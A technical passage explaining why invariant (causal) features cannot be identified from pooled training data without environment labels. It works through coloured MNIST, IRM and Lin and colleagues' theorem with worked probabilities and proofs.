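# Why pooled data alone cannot identify invariant features

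## Invariant features, spurious features and what pooling removes

A machine learning model that predicts a label from an input can use any feature of the input that correlates with the label in the training data. Some of these correlations hold wherever people collect the data. Others hold in one hospital or one year and weaken or reverse in the next. Researchers in *invariant learning* try to build predictors that use only the stable correlations, usually by comparing training data from several sources. The comparison needs a record of which example came from which source. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that without such a record, or some further assumption or extra information, the inputs and labels do not determine which features are stable.

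### Coloured digits from two sources

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a simple artificial example that later papers reuse. They started from MNIST, a public collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and labelled each image 0 if the digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9. They then flipped each label with probability one quarter, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label more often in one training set than in the other and mostly contradicted it in the test set.

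| Agreement with the label | Source 1 | Source 2 | Both sources pooled, equal shares | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the pooled examples. In the pooled digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does (85% against 75%), so a network trained this way relies mainly on colour. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, it reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sources and 17.1% on the test set, where guessing would have given 50%. A network given only greyscale versions of the same images reached 73.5% on the training sources and 73.0% on the test set.

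Anyone who can read digits knows to rely on the shape, but that knowledge comes from outside the data set. It is not available to a learning algorithm that receives only pixels and labels.

### Environments and the pooled distribution

An *environment* is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The two training sets of coloured digits are two environments; so would be two hospitals, or the same hospital before and after it bought a new scanner. An *environment label* is a record of which environment an example came from. *Pooled data* are examples from several environments merged into one set with the environment labels missing. If environment $e$ supplies a share $\alpha_e$ of the examples, the pooled data follow the mixture

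$$P(X,Y)=\sum_{e}\alpha_e\,P_e(X,Y),\qquad \alpha_e>0,\quad \sum_e \alpha_e=1.$$

A learner that receives shuffled pairs of inputs and labels can estimate the left-hand side as closely as the amount of data allows. The shares and the separate distributions on the right do not appear in the data. For a single feature $Z$ the consequence is easy to write down:

$$P(Y\mid Z=z)=\sum_e \frac{\alpha_e P_e(z)}{P(z)}\;P_e(Y\mid Z=z).$$

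The pooled relation between feature and label is an average of the relations in the environments, weighted by each environment's share of the examples with $Z=z$. Red and green are about equally common in both sources of coloured digits, so each source has a weight of about one half, and the pooled 85% for colour is the average of 80% and 90%. Two sources with 85% each, or with 70% and 100%, would have given the same pooled figure. Pooling therefore removes the variation between environments, which is what distinguishes colour from shape.

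### Why the direct causes of the label are stable

Determining which features are stable under which changes requires a model of how the data arise. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that produce each variable from its direct causes (its *parents*) and an independent noise term. The label's equation is $Y \leftarrow f_Y(\mathrm{Pa}(Y), N_Y)$, where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ denotes the parents of $Y$ and $N_Y$ its noise term. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, and Arjovsky and colleagues treat environments as different interventions on one underlying model. In the coloured digits, the shape and a random flip produce the label, the label and another random flip produce the colour, and only the equation for the colour differs between environments.

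Lin and colleagues use *invariant feature* to mean a direct cause of the label. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change between environments. In images, neither kind of feature is a separate column of the data, so Lin and colleagues write the input as $X=q(X_v,X_s)$, where $X_v$ are the invariant features, $X_s$ are the spurious ones and $q$ is a function that mixes them without losing information.

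Suppose now that every environment leaves the equation of $Y$ and the distribution of its noise alone, and that the noise is independent of the causes. Then for any value $c$ of the full set of direct causes

$$P_e(Y=y\mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)=c)=\Pr\big(f_Y(c,N_Y)=y\big),$$

and $e$ has dropped out of the right-hand side. Someone may change every other equation in the model, including those that produce the causes themselves, and the best prediction from the direct causes stays what it was. (The average error can still move a little if an intervention makes the hard cases more common. In the coloured digits every shape has the same 25% error rate, so even the average stays put.) The guarantee needs the complete set of causes. As Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out, the relation need not be stable if the predictor leaves some of them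 out.

No such argument works for an effect of the label, such as colour. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a colour depends on the probability of the colour given the label, which is set by the equation that changes.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a second example, with continuous variables, in which the regression coefficients show the instability. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise with the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on the cause $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any $\sigma^2$. Regressing $Y$ on both variables gives $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for the effect, $X_2$. These are about 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2=10$, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when $\sigma^2=20$. The effect gets nearly all the weight because it predicts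 $Y$ much more precisely than the cause does in these environments. An intervention that sets $X_2$ to a million makes the predictions of the two-variable regression useless but does not affect those of the regression on $X_1$ alone.

### Other meanings of "invariant"

Lin and colleagues note that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature, and the differences matter when judging what a method has recovered. Peters and colleagues require the whole distribution of $Y$ given the features to be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues require only the same conditional mean. In the Gaussian example, $X_1$ meets only the weaker requirement, because the noise in $Y$ has a different variance in each environment. For a binary label, the two requirements are equivalent, because the mean determines the distribution.

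*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines its target without mentioning causes. The target, called the maximal invariant predictor, is the representation of the input that carries the most information about the label among all those that make the label independent of the environment. It can include more than the direct causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that if no environment changes the equation of $Y$, and the environments vary enough to expose every missing cause and every effect, then a set of variables passes the stability test exactly when it contains all the direct causes and no descendant of $Y$ (a variable that $Y$ influences directly or indirectly). The direct causes are the smallest such set. Adding an irrelevant variable upstream of the label does not make the set fail the test.

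### What environment labels add

With environment labels, one can estimate $P_e(Y\mid Z)$ separately in each environment and see whether it changes. The estimate for colour changes from 80% to 90%, while the estimate for shape is 75% in both environments, so colour can be ruled out as an invariant feature.

*Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters and colleagues, makes this comparison using statistical tests. For every subset of the variables, it tests whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments. It then reports the variables common to all accepted subsets. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the reported set contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%. The procedure is conservative and may report few causes or none. With only one environment it reports none, because the empty set of variables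 passes trivially.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) carries the idea over to images and other inputs that do not come as a list of meaningful variables. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a single predictor $w$ on top of it that is the best possible one in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e,$$

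where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. A representation that includes colour violates the constraint, since the first source calls for less trust in colour than the second. In practice they replace the constraint by a penalty on the gradient of each environment's loss. On the coloured digits this gave 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set, close to the greyscale network. If there is just one environment, the constraint has no work to do and IRM reduces to ERM.

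Environment labels that are too coarse bring back part of the problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, photographs of cats and dogs differ in their background and in the photographer's signature, and each of the two labelled environments is itself a mixture. In both mixtures, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but the signature that goes with cats in one goes with dogs in the other. Comparing the two environments therefore rules out the signature as an invariant feature but not the background. Splitting each mixture into its two components shows that the background is unstable too. Peters and colleagues describe the same effect in statistical testing, where merging environments gives each test more data but lets the tests identify fewer causes.

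### Identifiability, sample size and optimization

A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Two processes are *observationally equivalent* if they give the observed variables the same distribution. If a quantity differs between two equivalent processes, it is not identifiable. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) gives this as the conventional definition in causal inference for independent draws from one distribution, which is how shuffled pooled data look to a learner. The term goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom *A general theory of identification* (2020) quotes on "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". Here the observed distribution is the pooled $P(X,Y)$ and the quantity is the set of direct causes of $Y$.

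Too little data is a different problem. Suppose the coloured digits have environment labels, but there are only 25 images from each source. The difference between 80% and 90% agreement is then about as large as its standard error, so nobody could confidently say that colour is unstable. With 2,500 images from each source, the difference is about ten standard errors. The feature was identifiable at both sample sizes, and the larger sample made it visible. Identifiability doesn't determine how much data is enough, which has to be calculated separately. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a model of decision-making in which one parameter was identifiable throughout, yet its estimation error fell by 27% when the number of choices under uncertainty doubled. Stability tests also have problems in finite samples, even with labels. Patel tried two natural designs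 that should have rejected a truly stable set 5% of the time, but one rejected it in 49% of cases and the other in all of them.

Failed optimization is another distinct problem. The practical IRM objective is non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts, and a run may stop at a poor solution even when a better one exists. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of this objective on coloured digits, most clearly in versions where colour is the invariant feature. The algorithm had the environment labels in those experiments, and a better optimizer or penalty might have helped.

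Even infinite data and a perfect optimizer would not resolve non-identifiability. Suppose two processes have the same pooled distribution, but shape is the only direct cause of the label in one and colour is the only direct cause in the other. An algorithm given only pooled data produces each output with the same probability under both processes. If it names shape with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ under the first process and at least $q$ under the second, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

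### Why the labels are often missing

Environment labels are sometimes missing because, as Liu and colleagues observe, people often merge several sources into one large data set without recording the source of each example. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, add that the labels are sometimes hard to obtain or that privacy rules forbid their use. There may also be too many candidate labels. For example, a medical image can come with a device number, a hospital and a department, and it is unclear which of these marks the change that matters.

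Standard practice deliberately removes some environment labels. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and its creators shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling suits a theory that assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, but Arjovsky and colleagues object that it discards the information that distinguishes stable from spurious correlations.

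Invariant learning methods originally required environment labels, so missing labels were a practical problem that could be solved by collecting them. In 2020 and 2021, new methods appeared that infer the environments from the pooled data. Liu and colleagues proposed learning the hidden environments and the invariant predictor together. Creager and colleagues reported that their method beat IRM on the coloured digits, even though only IRM had the true environment labels. If pooled data were enough to identify the invariant features, the labels would be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues responded by constructing a second process that produces the same pooled distribution as a simplified version of the coloured digits, but in which colour causes the label.

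## Two processes that produce the same pooled data

Lin and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to three binary variables: $X_1$ for the digit's shape, $X_2$ for its colour and $Y$ for the label. Half of the examples come from each of two environments.

In process A, the shape causes the label. $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in both environments the label equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75 and $1 - X_1$ otherwise. The colour then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same probabilities for their training images.

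In process B, the colour causes the label and the label causes the shape, which reverses the causal chain of process A. The colour $X_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label copies it with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape $X_1$ copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2. The invariant feature is therefore $X_1$ in A and $X_2$ in B.

### Deriving the pooled probabilities

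An example falls into one of four patterns: both features match the label, only $X_1$ does, only $X_2$ does, or neither does. Separate random draws decide whether each feature matches, so the probabilities multiply within an environment. In environment 1 of process A, both features match with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. In environment 2 the probability is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the two average 0.6375. The other entries follow the same way.

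| Features that match the label | A, env. 1 | A, env. 2 | A, pooled | B, env. 1 | B, env. 2 | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6000 | 0.6750 | **0.6375** | 0.6800 | 0.5950 | **0.6375** |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.1500 | 0.0750 | **0.1125** | 0.1200 | 0.1050 | **0.1125** |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.2000 | 0.2250 | **0.2125** | 0.1700 | 0.2550 | **0.2125** |
| Neither | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | **0.0375** | 0.0300 | 0.0450 | **0.0375** |

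The pooled columns coincide because only one factor varies between the environments of each process. The other factor comes out of the average:

$$\underbrace{0.75\cdot\tfrac{0.8+0.9}{2}}_{\text{process A}}\;=\;0.75\cdot 0.85\;=\;\underbrace{\tfrac{0.8+0.7}{2}\cdot 0.85}_{\text{process B}}.$$

A pattern does not determine the whole example, because both features can match the label whether it is 0 or 1. In both processes, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each pattern's probability is split equally between the two labels. The combination $X_1=X_2=Y=1$, for instance, has probability 0.31875 in both A and B. All eight combinations have the same probability in A as in B, so the two processes cannot be distinguished from pooled data.

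Process A leaves no trace in the data of having started with the shape. If $X_1$ is a fair coin toss and the label differs from it a quarter of the time, the label is also a fair coin toss, and $X_1$ differs from it a quarter of the time whichever value the label has. Tossing the coin for the label first, then making the shape differ from it a quarter of the time, therefore gives the same distribution of pairs. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* uses this equivalence, starting from the label in its equations and from the digit in its image experiments.

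People can disagree about the direction of causation even outside a toy example. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students. One reports the view that a digit's pixels are an effect of what the writer had in mind. The other replies that image labels are human annotations, so the pixels cause the labels.

The example also works with numbers other than 75% and 85%. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for graphs such as molecules, where the features are pieces of the graph. The invariant piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, and the spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After pooling, both pieces disagree with the label 20% of the time, and exchanging their roles does not change the pooled data.

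The same construction works for any pair of pooled rates. One process keeps the first feature's rate fixed and lets the second vary around its average, and the other does the reverse. A single environment with both rates fixed, at 75% agreement for shape and 85% for colour, also produces the same distribution as A and B, so one cannot even tell from the pooled data that there was more than one environment. Lin and colleagues' general theorem shows that the ambiguity extends to non-binary features.

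### What environment labels would reveal

Under process A, comparing the labelled environments rules out the colour, as it did for the coloured digits. Under process B, it rules out the shape, because the shape's agreement with the label falls from 80% to 70% while the colour's agreement stays at 85%.

Lin and colleagues state that IRM then selects the right feature under either process. A proof in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* supports this for the ideal form of IRM, with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor. With any two distinct environments of this kind, only two predictors satisfy IRM's constraint. One uses only the invariant feature, and the other ignores the input. IRM selects the first because its loss is lower.

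The evidence from labelled examples also builds up quickly. Each labelled example raises the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true process by about 0.017 on average, whichever process is true. A typical set of 1,000 labelled examples is therefore millions of times more probable under the true process than under the other.

Environment labels help only because the environments differ. If the colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both sources of process A, sorting the examples by source would have produced two identical tables. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make the same point for Gaussian data. They measure how much the average of the spurious features, given the invariant ones, changes between environments. When it does not change, the invariant features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited labelled data.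 *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) finds that adding environments that differ can resolve an ambiguity that similar environments leave open, but only in some cases.

Environment labels separate A from B, but they don't always separate A from a third process, in which the label comes first and produces both features. If the shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, this process gives the same data as A, even with environment labels, but the shape is a stable effect of the label. The test-based method of Peters and colleagues does not rule out this process. Even with environment labels, it would report no causes under process A, because the label is 0 half the time in both environments and the empty set of features therefore passes the test.

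### Why more pooled data cannot help

Suppose a learner receives $n$ shuffled examples and wants to know which process produced them. Let $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ be the numbers of examples in which both features match the label, only $X_1$ does, only $X_2$ does, and neither does. The probability of the sample $D$ is

$$P_A(D)=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n}0.6375^{\,n_{11}}\;0.1125^{\,n_{10}}\;0.2125^{\,n_{01}}\;0.0375^{\,n_{00}}=P_B(D).$$

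The likelihood ratio $P_A(D)/P_B(D)$ is therefore exactly 1 for every possible sample, however large. A million examples would determine the four probabilities to about three decimal places, but the probabilities are the same under both processes.

Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about belief. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) writes it for two competing models as

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

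The last factor normally changes the odds. In an example from the same overview, the record of 98,451 births is about 19 times as probable if boys and girls are equally likely as it is under a rival model with an unknown rate, which raises the probability that they are equally likely from 50% to 95%. For processes A and B the factor is 1, so someone who starts at 50% for process A and someone who starts at 90% will both stay where they started, however much pooled data they see.

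Pooled data can shift a belief about which feature is invariant, and this shift is easy to mistake for learning. Suppose someone starts out knowing neither the agreement rates nor which feature is the cause, but believes that the direct cause is the better predictor in four problems out of five. Once a few hundred examples show that $X_2$ predicts better than $X_1$, their probability that $X_2$ is the cause rises from 50% to 80%. It stays at 80% however many examples follow.

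Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain that data can change beliefs about a non-identifiable quantity if the prior ties it to an identifiable one, but once the identifiable quantity is known, more data doesn't change those beliefs. In the example, the 80% comes entirely from the belief about causes and predictors, which the pooled data cannot test.

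The argument does not depend on Bayesian reasoning. A and B give the same distribution of pooled data, so any learning algorithm, randomized or not, has the same distribution of outputs under both. Chen and colleagues likewise prove for their graphs that an algorithm that finds the invariant piece under one process chooses the same piece under the other, where it is spurious.

Holding back part of the pooled data for validation doesn't help either. Under both processes, predicting from the colour is right on 85% of the held-out examples, and predicting from the shape is right on 75%. Validation therefore favours the colour, which is correct under B but wrong under A.

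Letting the learner choose its own trials would also not help if every trial it can make has the same outcomes under both hypotheses. *ExpEvolve* (2026) has a theorem of this form for agents that try out programs in one environment and are then evaluated in another. It assumes that two hypotheses predict identical observations for every program the agent could try, but that the best program in the second environment depends on which hypothesis is true. An agent that can intervene directly on the shape or the colour is in a better position, because A and B predict different outcomes for those interventions.

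Chen and colleagues propose excluding such cases with an extra assumption, called variation consistency, that the same feature, whether invariant or spurious, has the stronger correlation with the label in every environment. This excludes their own example, where the spurious piece is stronger in one environment and weaker in the other. It does not resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. Colour is the stronger feature in both environments of process A (80% and 90% against 75%) and of process B (85% against 80% and 70%). Both processes therefore satisfy the assumption and still produce the same pooled data. To tell them apart, one would have to know in advance whether the stronger feature is spurious or invariant.

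### What the wrong choice costs

In the test data, Lin and colleagues make the spurious feature agree with the label only 10% of the time and leave the invariant feature's rate of agreement unchanged. The accuracy of each simple rule then depends on which process produced the data.

| Rule | Test accuracy under A | Test accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the shape, $X_1$ | 75% | 10% |
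| Always follow the colour, $X_2$ | 10% | 85% |

ERM chooses the second row. The two features agree in 67.5% of the pooled examples, and in those the label matches both features 94% of the time. When the features disagree, the label matches the colour 65% of the time. Always following the colour therefore gives the fewest errors on the pooled data. Under process A, this rule is wrong on 90% of the test examples.

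The ERM predictor's errors add more to the loss because its predictions are confident. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* codes the labels as −1 and +1, uses half the squared error as the loss, and finds a test loss of 0.985 for the ERM predictor under these conditions. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5, and using only the shape gives 0.375.

A cautious learner might choose between the two rules at random. If it follows the shape with probability $p$ and the colour otherwise, its expected test accuracy is $0.10+0.65p$ under A and $0.85-0.75p$ under B. The lower of the two accuracies is highest when they are equal, at $p\approx 0.536$, where both are 44.8%. This is better than the 10% the learner risks by always following one rule, but worse than the 50% it would get by ignoring the features and tossing a coin.

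### No rule guarantees more than a coin flip

Other rules are possible, including some that predict the opposite of both features when they agree. Let $r$ be the probability that a rule follows the features when they agree, and $q$ the probability that it follows $X_1$ when they disagree. These two numbers are enough to compute the accuracy of any rule fixed before the test data arrive. A rule might treat the input (1, 1) differently from (0, 0), but only the average affects accuracy because 0 and 1 are symmetric. If the rule depends on a random training sample, $r$ and $q$ are averages over samples, and they are the same under A and B.

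The accuracy is $r$ times the probability that both features match the label, plus $1-r$ times the probability that neither does, plus $q$ times the probability that only $X_1$ does, plus $1-q$ times the probability that only $X_2$ does. Under process A, when the colour matches the label 10% of the time, these four probabilities are 0.075, 0.225, 0.675 and 0.025, so the accuracy is $0.25-0.15r+0.65q$.

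If the learner knew that the spurious feature would agree with the label exactly 10% of the time, it could infer that when the two features agree, both are usually wrong. Setting $r=0$ and $q\approx 0.464$ then guarantees 55.2% accuracy under both processes. But this rule depends on the correlation reversing. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time instead, the rule is right only 18% of the time under A and 12% under B.

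Suppose, then, that the learner knows only that the agreement will lie somewhere between 10% and 90%. Accuracy changes linearly with the agreement rate, so its lowest value is always at one end of the range. A rule that guarantees accuracy $t$ must satisfy four linear constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A, 10\%:}\quad & 0.25-0.15r+0.65q\;\ge\; t\\
\text{A, 90\%:}\quad & 0.25+0.65r-0.15q\;\ge\; t\\
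\text{B, 10\%:}\quad & 0.90-0.05r-0.75q\;\ge\; t\\
\text{B, 90\%:}\quad & 0.10+0.75r+0.05q\;\ge\; t
\end{aligned}$$

At $r=q=0.5$ all four left-hand sides equal 0.5, so a guarantee of 50% is possible. To see that nothing higher is, multiply the first constraint by 99, the second by 29 and the third by 80, and add them. The terms in $r$ cancel ($-14.85+18.85-4=0$), as do the terms in $q$ ($64.35-4.35-60=0$). What remains is

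$$104\;\ge\;208\,t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\le 0.5.$$

The multipliers give the probabilities (99/208, 29/208 and 80/208) with which an opponent could choose among these three test conditions. In the resulting mixture, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever values the features take, so no rule can beat chance. Reaching 50% accuracy in every condition also requires $r=q=0.5$. Tossing a coin and always predicting 1 both meet that requirement.

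A learner that knew the process could guarantee 75% accuracy under A and 85% under B by following the cause. Without that knowledge, it can guarantee more than 50% only by assuming something about the test environments. For example, if the spurious feature matched the label at least half the time in every test environment, the learner could guarantee 64.6% under both processes by following the features when they agree and following $X_1$ with probability 7/12 when they disagree. It cannot check this assumption from the pooled data.

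## The general theorem, its proof and its reach

The two binary processes are one case of a general result. Lin and colleagues start from any structural causal model with invariant features $X_v$, spurious features $X_s$, a label $Y$ and pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$. Their Theorem 1 states that there is a second model, with invariant features $X_v'$ and spurious features $X_s'$, such that

$$X_v'\neq X_v,\qquad X_v'\cap X_s\neq\emptyset,\qquad P'(X,Y)=P(X,Y).$$

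The second model generates exactly the same pooled data as the original, but at least one feature that is spurious in the original is a direct cause of the label in the second model.

The theorem assumes $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$, which Lin and colleagues neither explain nor use in the proof. A more useful condition would be that the spurious features carry some information about the label. If they were pure noise, $X_s$ would appear in the rival's equation for $Y$ but have no effect on $Y$, so it would not be a cause.

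### Reversing a process with quantiles

Suppose there is only one invariant feature. The rival exchanges the roles, so that $X_v'=X_s$ and $X_s'=X_v$. It has to generate the new cause first, then the label, then the remaining feature, and any joint distribution factorizes in that order:

$$P(X_s,Y,X_v)=P(X_s)\;P(Y\mid X_s)\;P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

A structural causal model also needs an equation for each variable, with its own independent noise. Lin and colleagues get these equations from the inverse of the conditional distribution function. Let $F(y\mid x)=P(Y\le y\mid X_s=x)$, let $\eta_1$ be uniform noise between 0 and 1, independent of the new cause, and set

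$$Y'=\inf\{y: F(y\mid X_v')\ge \eta_1\}.$$

This is the smallest label value at which the distribution function reaches $\eta_1$. It is at most $y$ exactly when $\eta_1\le F(y\mid X_v')$, which happens with probability $F(y\mid X_v')$, so $Y'$ has the required distribution. In the coloured digits, 15% of the pooled examples with $X_2=1$ are labelled 0, so when $X_2=1$ the equation gives 0 if $\eta_1\le 0.15$ and 1 otherwise.

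The same step produces the remaining feature, using fresh noise $\eta_2$ and the distribution of $X_v$ given $Y$ and $X_s$. If the learner sees only a scrambled input $X=q(X_v,X_s)$, such as an image, the rival uses the same function $q$ with its arguments swapped.

A Gaussian example shows what the new equations look like. In the original process, $X_1$ is standard normal, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent standard normal noise, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus further noise of the same kind. Reversing the order gives

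$$X_2=\sqrt{3}\,N_0,\qquad Y=\tfrac23X_2+\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,N_1,\qquad X_1=\tfrac12Y+\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,N_2,$$

where $N_0$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Under both sets of equations, $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ have variances 1, 2 and 3. The covariance is 2 between $Y$ and $X_2$ and 1 for each of the other pairs. These numbers fix a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the two processes are observationally equivalent.

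When there are several invariant features, Lin and colleagues demote only one of them. They pick a coordinate $X_v^{(j)}$, write $X_v^{(-j)}$ for the others, and set

$$X_v'=(X_v^{(-j)},\,X_s),\qquad X_s'=X_v^{(j)}.$$

All the spurious features become causes, and the chosen coordinate becomes the only spurious feature. The two quantile steps work as before, with $X_v^{(-j)}$ added to the conditions.

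The same idea produces many more rivals than the proof needs. One can choose any set of features as the causes, generate the label from them, and generate the remaining features one at a time, each from its distribution given everything that came before. Lin and colleagues test their method on house prices with 17 predictor variables. If every variable adds some information about the price no matter which others are already known, any of the 131,071 non-empty subsets could be the set of direct causes.

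### Environments for the rival process

In their published proof, Lin and colleagues show that the rival matches the pooled distribution, but they do not construct environments between which its spurious feature varies. The proof does not need such environments if "spurious" just means "not a direct cause". But Chen and colleagues assume *variation sufficiency*: for every spurious feature, there are two training environments in which its relation to the label differs. Someone who makes this assumption could reject a rival without such environments.

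A short argument, which is not part of the published proof, supplies them. Keep $P(x_v')$ and $P(y\mid x_v')$ the same everywhere, and split the distribution of the new spurious feature into two:

$$P_{\pm}(x_s'\mid y,x_v')=P(x_s'\mid y,x_v')\,\big[1\pm h(x_s',y,x_v')\big],\qquad |h|\le 1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[h\mid y,x_v']=0.$$

No probability is negative, because $|h|$ never exceeds 1. Both distributions sum to one, because $h$ averages to zero for every combination of the label and the new causes. If each environment supplies half the examples, the terms in $h$ cancel and the pooled distribution equals the original. The label's equation is the same in both environments, so $X_v'$ is invariant, while the distribution of $X_s'$ changes.

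In process B, $h$ is $1/15$ when the shape matches the label and $-1/5$ when it does not, so the pooled match rate of 75% becomes 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. In the Gaussian example, $h$ can be $1/2$ when the noise $N_2$ is positive and $-1/2$ when it is negative. The noise is then positive 75% of the time in one environment and 25% of the time in the other, but its pooled distribution is still normal. The original process can be split into environments in the same way, with the noise in $X_2$ varying instead.

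A feature's distribution can change without changing what we can infer about the label from it. By Bayes' rule, the label's probabilities given all the features change only if $h$ takes different values for two labels that are both possible with those features. Both examples meet this condition.

We can use the same method to vary the distribution of the causes. We multiply $P(x_v')$ by $1\pm g(x_v')$, where $g$ has mean zero and never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and combine the two signs in all four ways to get four environments of equal size. The extra terms cancel as before. In process B, for example, each of the two agreement rates for the shape could occur in two environments, one where the colour is 1 in 60% of the examples and one where it is 1 in 40%. We can vary the shape in process A in the same way.

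With environment labels and enough data, the test-based method of Peters and colleagues would now find the right cause under either process, because no other set of features, including the empty set, passes the stability test. The environments also have the three properties that the identifiability result in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* requires: omitting a true cause breaks the invariance, adding a spurious feature exposes a difference between environments, and spurious features cannot exactly make up for a missing cause. Yet the pooled data are the same as in the original example, so the more varied environments do not help a learner who has no environment labels.

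Even with labels, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct labelled data in which an exhaustive search finds the single invariant direction from a number of examples polynomial in the size of the problem. Any polynomial-time algorithm that found it from the same data would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they assume is hard. They do not claim that this assumption follows from better-known conjectures.

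The split fails when the label and the new causes determine the new spurious feature. The feature then has only one possible value for each combination of label and causes, so an $h$ with mean zero must be zero there. If the digit's shape always matched the label, the pooled rate of 100% could only be an average of 100% and 100%. A rival in which the label produces the shape would still fit the pooled data, but the shape would be a stable effect. Someone who assumes variation sufficiency could therefore rule out that rival, which would leave the shape as the only possible cause.

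### Restricting the class of models

Lin and colleagues allow the second model to be any structural causal model, with equations of any form, and the quantile construction depends on this generality. A learner who knows that the true process belongs to a smaller class can rule out competing models outside that class. Some causal discovery methods do this by restricting how noise enters the equations.

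In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) assume *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. This excludes influences that cancel exactly. They also need a feature that is independent of the label but related to the spurious features.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital scans half of its patients with an old scanner and half with a new one, and that half of the patients in each group are ill. Both illness and the new scanner make images brighter. On the old scanner, 10% of healthy patients and 50% of ill patients have bright images. On the new one, the figures are 50% and 90%. Theorem 1 suggests a rival in which the brightness causes the illness. The pooled data fix the proportions that the rival has to reproduce:

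| Scanner | Bright images | Ill, among bright images | Ill, among dark images | Ill, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 83% | 36% | 50% |
| New | 70% | 64% | 17% | 50% |

In this rival, brightness makes illness more likely and the new scanner makes more images bright. The new scanner is still not associated with more illness, because at any given brightness it lowers the probability of illness by just enough to cancel this effect. Faithfulness excludes this coincidence, so brightness cannot be a cause of the illness.

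Tan and colleagues are right that their method does not violate the impossibility result, because they have added an assumption. The rival fits the data perfectly, so the data cannot confirm the assumption. Faithfulness does not help with the coloured digits either, because processes A and B are both faithful and neither has a feature that is independent of the label.

Richer labels alone are not enough. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) argues that a single label gives too little information to learn invariant mechanisms, and that a language model's written reasoning could show whether an answer relies on a spurious feature. Lin and colleagues prove their theorem for a label with one component, but the quantile construction can also generate a long output one component at a time. Written reasoning therefore helps only if one assumes it accurately reflects how the answer came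 about, a condition Lopez-Paz also states.

### A rival can be implausible

Theorem 1 guarantees that a rival exists, but the rival may be less plausible than the original, and its equations sometimes look contrived. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, the invariant feature comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at $-1$ and $+1$. The label is $-1$ or $+1$ and matches the sign of the invariant feature 90% of the time. The spurious feature comes from a normal distribution centred at the label in about 85% of the pooled examples and at the opposite value in the rest.

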